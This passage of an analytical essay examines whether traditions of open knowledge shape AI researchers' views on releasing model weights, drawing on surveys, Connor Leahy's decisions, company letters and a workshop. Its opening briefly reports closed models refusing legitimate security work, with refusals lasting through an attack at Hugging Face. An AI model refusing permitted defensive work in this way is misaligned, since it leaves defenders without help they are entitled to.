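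To learn whether open weights add anything for defenders, researchers could give some security teams a monitored service and others a model to run themselves, then measure how long each team takes to get a working patch to users. Commey also wants to know how often closed models refuse legitimate security work and how long it takes to get a refusal lifted. A service may be good enough for most defenders if refusals are rare and companies lift them in minutes. But if refusals regularly last through an attack, as they did for Hugging Face, defenders need a model they can run themselves.

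The United States set up a public clearing house in July to report flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. It could collect some of these figures, though its announcement included no repair times.

Researchers can't wait for enough biological attacks to measure misuse by counting them. They can instead ask beginners to attempt harmless laboratory tasks, giving some an unrestricted open model and others only the internet and older models. The difference in the groups' performance would show how much the new model adds to a beginner's skill. To measure how well defenders can respond, health agencies would have to practise with a harmless substitute for a pathogen and time how long it takes to go from a new genetic sequence to a vaccine or drug that people can get.

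## Whether these traditions shape attitudes or supply arguments

What could change researchers' minds about release depends partly on where their views came from. Experiments on attack and defence would persuade them only if their views depend on how much harm a release does. Someone who regards openness as a duty may not care how quickly a hospital can patch its software, and someone who earns a living by selling access to a model may avoid finding out.

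One explanation is that researchers absorb from teachers and colleagues the belief that knowledge should be shared, as Robert Merton thought scientists do, until keeping a result secret feels wrong. Another is that a licence, a conference rule or a project's volunteers leave researchers little choice, whatever they privately think. A third is that researchers choose for other reasons, such as money or fun, and then defend the choice in the language of a tradition their audience respects.

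The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When a researcher changes employer | When openness becomes costly | Who should agree with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed values | The view stays much the same | The researcher keeps sharing | People with the same training, even at rival companies |
| Outside constraint | Behaviour changes at once, but the private view may not | The researcher shares only what the rules require | People under the same rules act alike, whatever they think |
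| Borrowed words | The view and the reasons both change to suit the new job | The researcher finds a reason to stop | People with the same interests, whatever their training |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. A student who publishes because her supervisor expects it may come to believe in publishing. People also change their minds because they learn something, which can look like opportunism to others. Checking whether they said beforehand what would change their minds helps tell the two apart.

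### What researchers told two surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

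Each respondent saw three of seven parts of a research project and said how openly researchers should share each one. For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, that "it must be shared every time", but only 22% chose it for the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share models, code and training data.

Fifty-nine percent also agreed that research institutions should review risky work before publication, though only 20% agreed strongly. The question described a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing, which people could support without wanting anyone to have the power to block a paper.

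In 2019, at most about a fifth of respondents held a view as strict as the one often attributed to people who defend open models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes that view as "an ideological commitment that weights should always be public" and calls for weighing costs and benefits instead. The 2019 question did not mention dangerous models, so some of the respondents who held the strict view might have made an exception for those.

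The gap between 84% and 22% fits all three explanations. Merton's norm applies more clearly to a description of a method than to a file of weights. But conferences also expect papers to describe their methods. Describing a method also earns citations, while publishing a model takes extra work and may help a competitor.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers in what they wanted people to share. If researchers simply adopted views that suited their employers, those in industry should have favoured more secrecy. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers just borrow open-knowledge arguments to justify such views, but at most about 225 people rated each part of a project, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. It also left out industry researchers who don't publish at conferences, who may be the most comfortable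 with secrecy.

The survey covered what people would give up for a principle only in relation to military work. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to build lethal autonomous weapons. A similar question about openness would have helped test whether people had absorbed it as a value, although they don't always do what they say they would.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger and newer survey that asked directly about open models. The research team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take part in June and July 2024, reported a 7.6% response rate and analysed 4,260 replies. Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The survey deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so one person may have pictured downloadable weights and another a model with all its training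 data.

Neither survey asked whether a developer should publish a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also can't show whether opinion has moved towards openness, because the claim that advanced models should be open is much weaker than the claim that researchers must share every trained model. Opinions may have changed since the surveys. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that researchers answered before reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, had arrived. They also answered nearly two years before Claude Mythos Preview.

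Other answers in the survey suggest that few researchers hold the hacker ethic in its broad form. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some kind of constraint. Since most also wanted open models, a fair number must have wanted both open models and limits on training data. Someone who believed that all information should be free would be unlikely to want limits on using information that is already public.

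Distrust of large companies may explain this combination better. A majority of respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, and people who think so might want companies to take less and publish more. This is a guess about motives, because people can agree with two statements without holding one because of the other.

Researchers also took misuse seriously. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, the most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. Two thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, a view that the deepfake developers who compared themselves to paint makers presumably don't share.

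Some support for openness may come from a belief about the future rather than a value. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the survey's first report, found that just over half of respondents thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. Anyone who expects a capability to arrive regardless has less reason to withhold it, whatever they learned about sharing.

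### Connor Leahy's changes of mind

Connor Leahy has withheld a model, helped to publish several, and campaigned for a ban on some AI, explaining his reasons each time. His case can show how one person's view changed, which the surveys can't, though he is unusual and most of the evidence comes from him.

On 6 June 2019 Leahy published an essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*, about his attempt to copy GPT-2. He planned to release the copy but asked readers for arguments that might prove him wrong. A week later he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the copy private.

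In an *Addendum* to that announcement, Leahy wrote that his copy was much worse than the original. On one standard test of text prediction, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still held it back, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it "would undermine my overall message".

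Leahy gave up little by withholding a weak model. But he could also have used its weakness as a good excuse to publish it, and he did not. He may have wanted the respect of the people who had argued with him, including OpenAI staff who had helped him measure the model. Whatever his motives, he still called himself a hacker while he kept the model private, so identifying with that tradition did not determine his decision.

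Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University made the opposite choice and published the weights of their own copy of GPT-2 so that other people could build on them. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's delay relied on the model being hard to copy. They wrote after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version, so they had less reason to worry than Leahy had in June. Leahy and the Brown group all worked in a field that publishes freely, so that background alone can't explain why only Leahy held back.

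A year later Leahy helped start EleutherAI. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast interview from around 2022, he described it as a hobby project by "bored hackers" stuck at home during the pandemic. Someone joked about building a model like GPT-3, someone else took the joke seriously, and they asked whether it was a good thing to do only as the project grew. He gave a similar account on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 033*), where he said the first motives were fun and curiosity about how hard such models were to build and how they worked inside.

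By Leahy's own account, EleutherAI found at least some of its public reasons for releasing models after it had decided to start building them. This is the best evidence in his story that open-knowledge traditions supplied arguments rather than shaped attitudes. But people can still act on a reason they find late. Leahy had noticed that training a large model is very expensive while studying a finished one is cheap, so one group could pay for the training and let many safety researchers study the result. That reason supports publishing a model of ordinary strength but gives little support for publishing an unusually dangerous one.

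EleutherAI set a similar limit on openness. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that making everything public had "never been our stance". He said some loosely associated groups did believe in it, but he strongly disagreed with them. He also admitted to an impulse to "science all the time" and let politicians deal with the consequences, but he rejected this as a bad way to think. He seems to have absorbed the value and then decided to overrule it.

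In the same interview he predicted that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous AI system, and said that person should not release it. He also thought it was hopeless to tell people not to work on AI. By 2026 he had clearly become more hopeful about political limits. According to Modern CTO's *Episode 960*, he had stopped running Conjecture, the safety company he founded after EleutherAI, and was arguing that the safest course might be a ban on superintelligence, a narrower demand than stopping all work on AI.

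He now campaigns for such limits for a living, so his current statements are weak evidence of why he supports them. His earlier statements are better evidence. When he was still defending EleutherAI's releases, he had already said that some systems should stay private, so he is unlikely to have invented the idea to suit a new employer. His view seems to have followed his estimate of the danger more closely than it followed any tradition.

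Having published models also makes Leahy a more credible advocate of restrictions, because nobody can easily say that he doesn't understand the case for openness. ControlAI, the campaign group he now helps to lead, introduces him in its profile *Connor Leahy* as the founder of a community that "built the first open-source LLMs" (large language models).

### Rival companies and two letters

Companies provide another test, since their financial interests are clearer than most individuals'. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell access to closed models, yet OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights and Anthropic refused. If selling closed models alone determined a company's view, the three should have agreed. Shared experience didn't produce agreement either. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic had both worked at OpenAI and helped write its 2019 post about withholding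 GPT-2.

Interests could still explain it less obviously. Signing required little of a company, which might have signed to please customers or officials. A company's signature is also weak evidence of what its researchers think. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, but added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority. Since colleagues at the same company disagreed, their employer's interests can't fully explain what they believed.

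Meta's history better fits the view that these traditions supply arguments. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that when the weights of the first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta tried to have them taken down. In July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg published a letter calling open source necessary for a good future. Meta released the weights before it announced the principle, as one would expect if the principle mainly served to defend the choice. But Meta might also have been sincerely persuaded by what outside developers did with the leaked model, which would fit the same order of events.

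Individual employees released their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, four days after the companies' letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They included Amodei, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for Safe Superintelligence Inc. The signers worried that intense competition and AI that automates AI research were making progress too fast.

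The employees' letter addressed the speed of development, not who should have the weights, so a person could consistently support both letters. Pachocki signed the employees' letter, and his company signed the other. The 1,324 signatures are not evidence that the signers oppose open models or that biosecurity influenced them.

The letter does suggest that outside constraints affect what researchers do. Its signatories were helping to build the technology whose pace they wanted someone to be able to control, but a laboratory that slowed down alone would risk losing to its rivals. The deepfake developers faced a smaller version of this problem because they could no longer easily change their licence. In both cases, judging people's preferences only by what they build or publish would be misleading.

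However, signing required little sacrifice. Anthropic's employees had little to fear because their chief executive had also signed, and the leading companies might gain from a speed limit that bound everyone. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the letter and chose not to sign it.

Clark's concern lasted through a change of employer. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Clark looked back on OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. By then anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. Clark compared forecasting to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. He kept the underlying worry, and in 2026 he signed the employees' letter. We would expect the worry to last if it came from values he had absorbed, but Clark moved from one closed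 laboratory to another, so he had little pressure to give it up. A researcher who moved from a closed laboratory to a company that publishes its weights would be a better test.

### What openness is for

People who work on open technology are unsure how far openness should go. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop for which 75 people registered. Organisers invited people with experience of open-source software and open AI, and specialists in subjects such as human rights and equity. Just over half worked in academia, a fifth in civil society and about 15% in industry.

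On the second day, groups of seven to nine people imagined the world they wanted in ten years and then listed actions to help bring it about. They largely agreed that they wanted shared prosperity, less concentrated power, and AI that belonged to everyone as a common resource, but they disagreed about the actions.

Some participants treated openness as an end in itself, while others valued it only where it served aims such as fairness. One group's list included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Elsewhere, one proposal would protect open developers from legal penalties, and another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm. Participants also disagreed about whether publishing more models was enough, or whether people needed training, computing power and a say in decisions to benefit from openness.

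The disagreement about ends and means resembles the 1998 split between free software and open source. People can absorb a strong liking for openness and still have to decide for themselves what it is for, so two researchers with the same training might reach opposite conclusions about releasing a dangerous model.

The exceptions to openness that participants proposed mostly concerned consent, privacy, culture and the safety of vulnerable groups, whereas biosecurity's exceptions are for findings that could help someone start a pandemic. People in the open movement can therefore accept limits on openness for their own reasons, and a researcher who accepts such limits need not have taken them from biology.

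Smith and colleagues also explain why the language of openness is so useful to companies. Respectable values support many different degrees of openness, so a company can find a value to justify almost any release it decides on. A sincere company and an opportunistic one could publish the same statement, which makes it hard to tell when a company is using the language without holding the values. This doesn't show that any particular company was insincere.

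The workshop can't show how common these views are, because most participants came from the United States and the organisers chose them through invitations and nominations. Participants seldom disagreed openly, so Smith and colleagues mostly inferred the tensions from proposals that were hard to reconcile. That makes it hard to know how firmly anyone held a position or whether anyone changed their mind.

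### Following researchers over time

Zhang and colleagues recommended panel studies, which put the same questions to the same people at intervals. Neither their survey nor the later one did this, and interviews such as Leahy's rely on people's memories of why they acted. A panel could begin with doctoral students before they look for jobs, because people tend to choose employers whose views they already share. Some would later join closed laboratories, and others universities or companies that publish weights. If their answers moved towards their new employer's position within a year or two, that would suggest the open-knowledge traditions supply arguments rather than shape attitudes. If their answers stayed the same, it would seem more likely that the traditions had shaped their attitudes.

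The questions would have to be more specific than those in existing surveys. Respondents could say whether they would publish a description of a method, the weights of an ordinary model, or the weights of a model that writes working exploits. They could also say what they would publish if their employer left the decision to them. Comparing those answers with what they have published would show how much outside constraints mattered, while relying less on people's ability to report their own motives.

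A simple experiment could test whether the term "open-source" itself makes people more likely to approve of a release. Half of the respondents would read that a company planned to "open-source" a model, and the other half that it planned to let anyone download the weights. If more people approved of the first description, the tradition's vocabulary would be affecting their judgment, since both descriptions refer to the same release. The result would show how audiences respond to the term, but not whether the people who use it believe in the tradition.

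Any new study would also need to reach researchers in China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models. In O'Donovan and colleagues' English-only survey, just 8% of respondents who said where they worked named China. Zhang and colleagues received so few responses from researchers in China that they left that group out of one comparison. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek publishes its work for cultural reasons, but neither survey can show whether Chinese engineers agree with him, or whether the culture he meant was influenced by Merton or the hackers at MIT.
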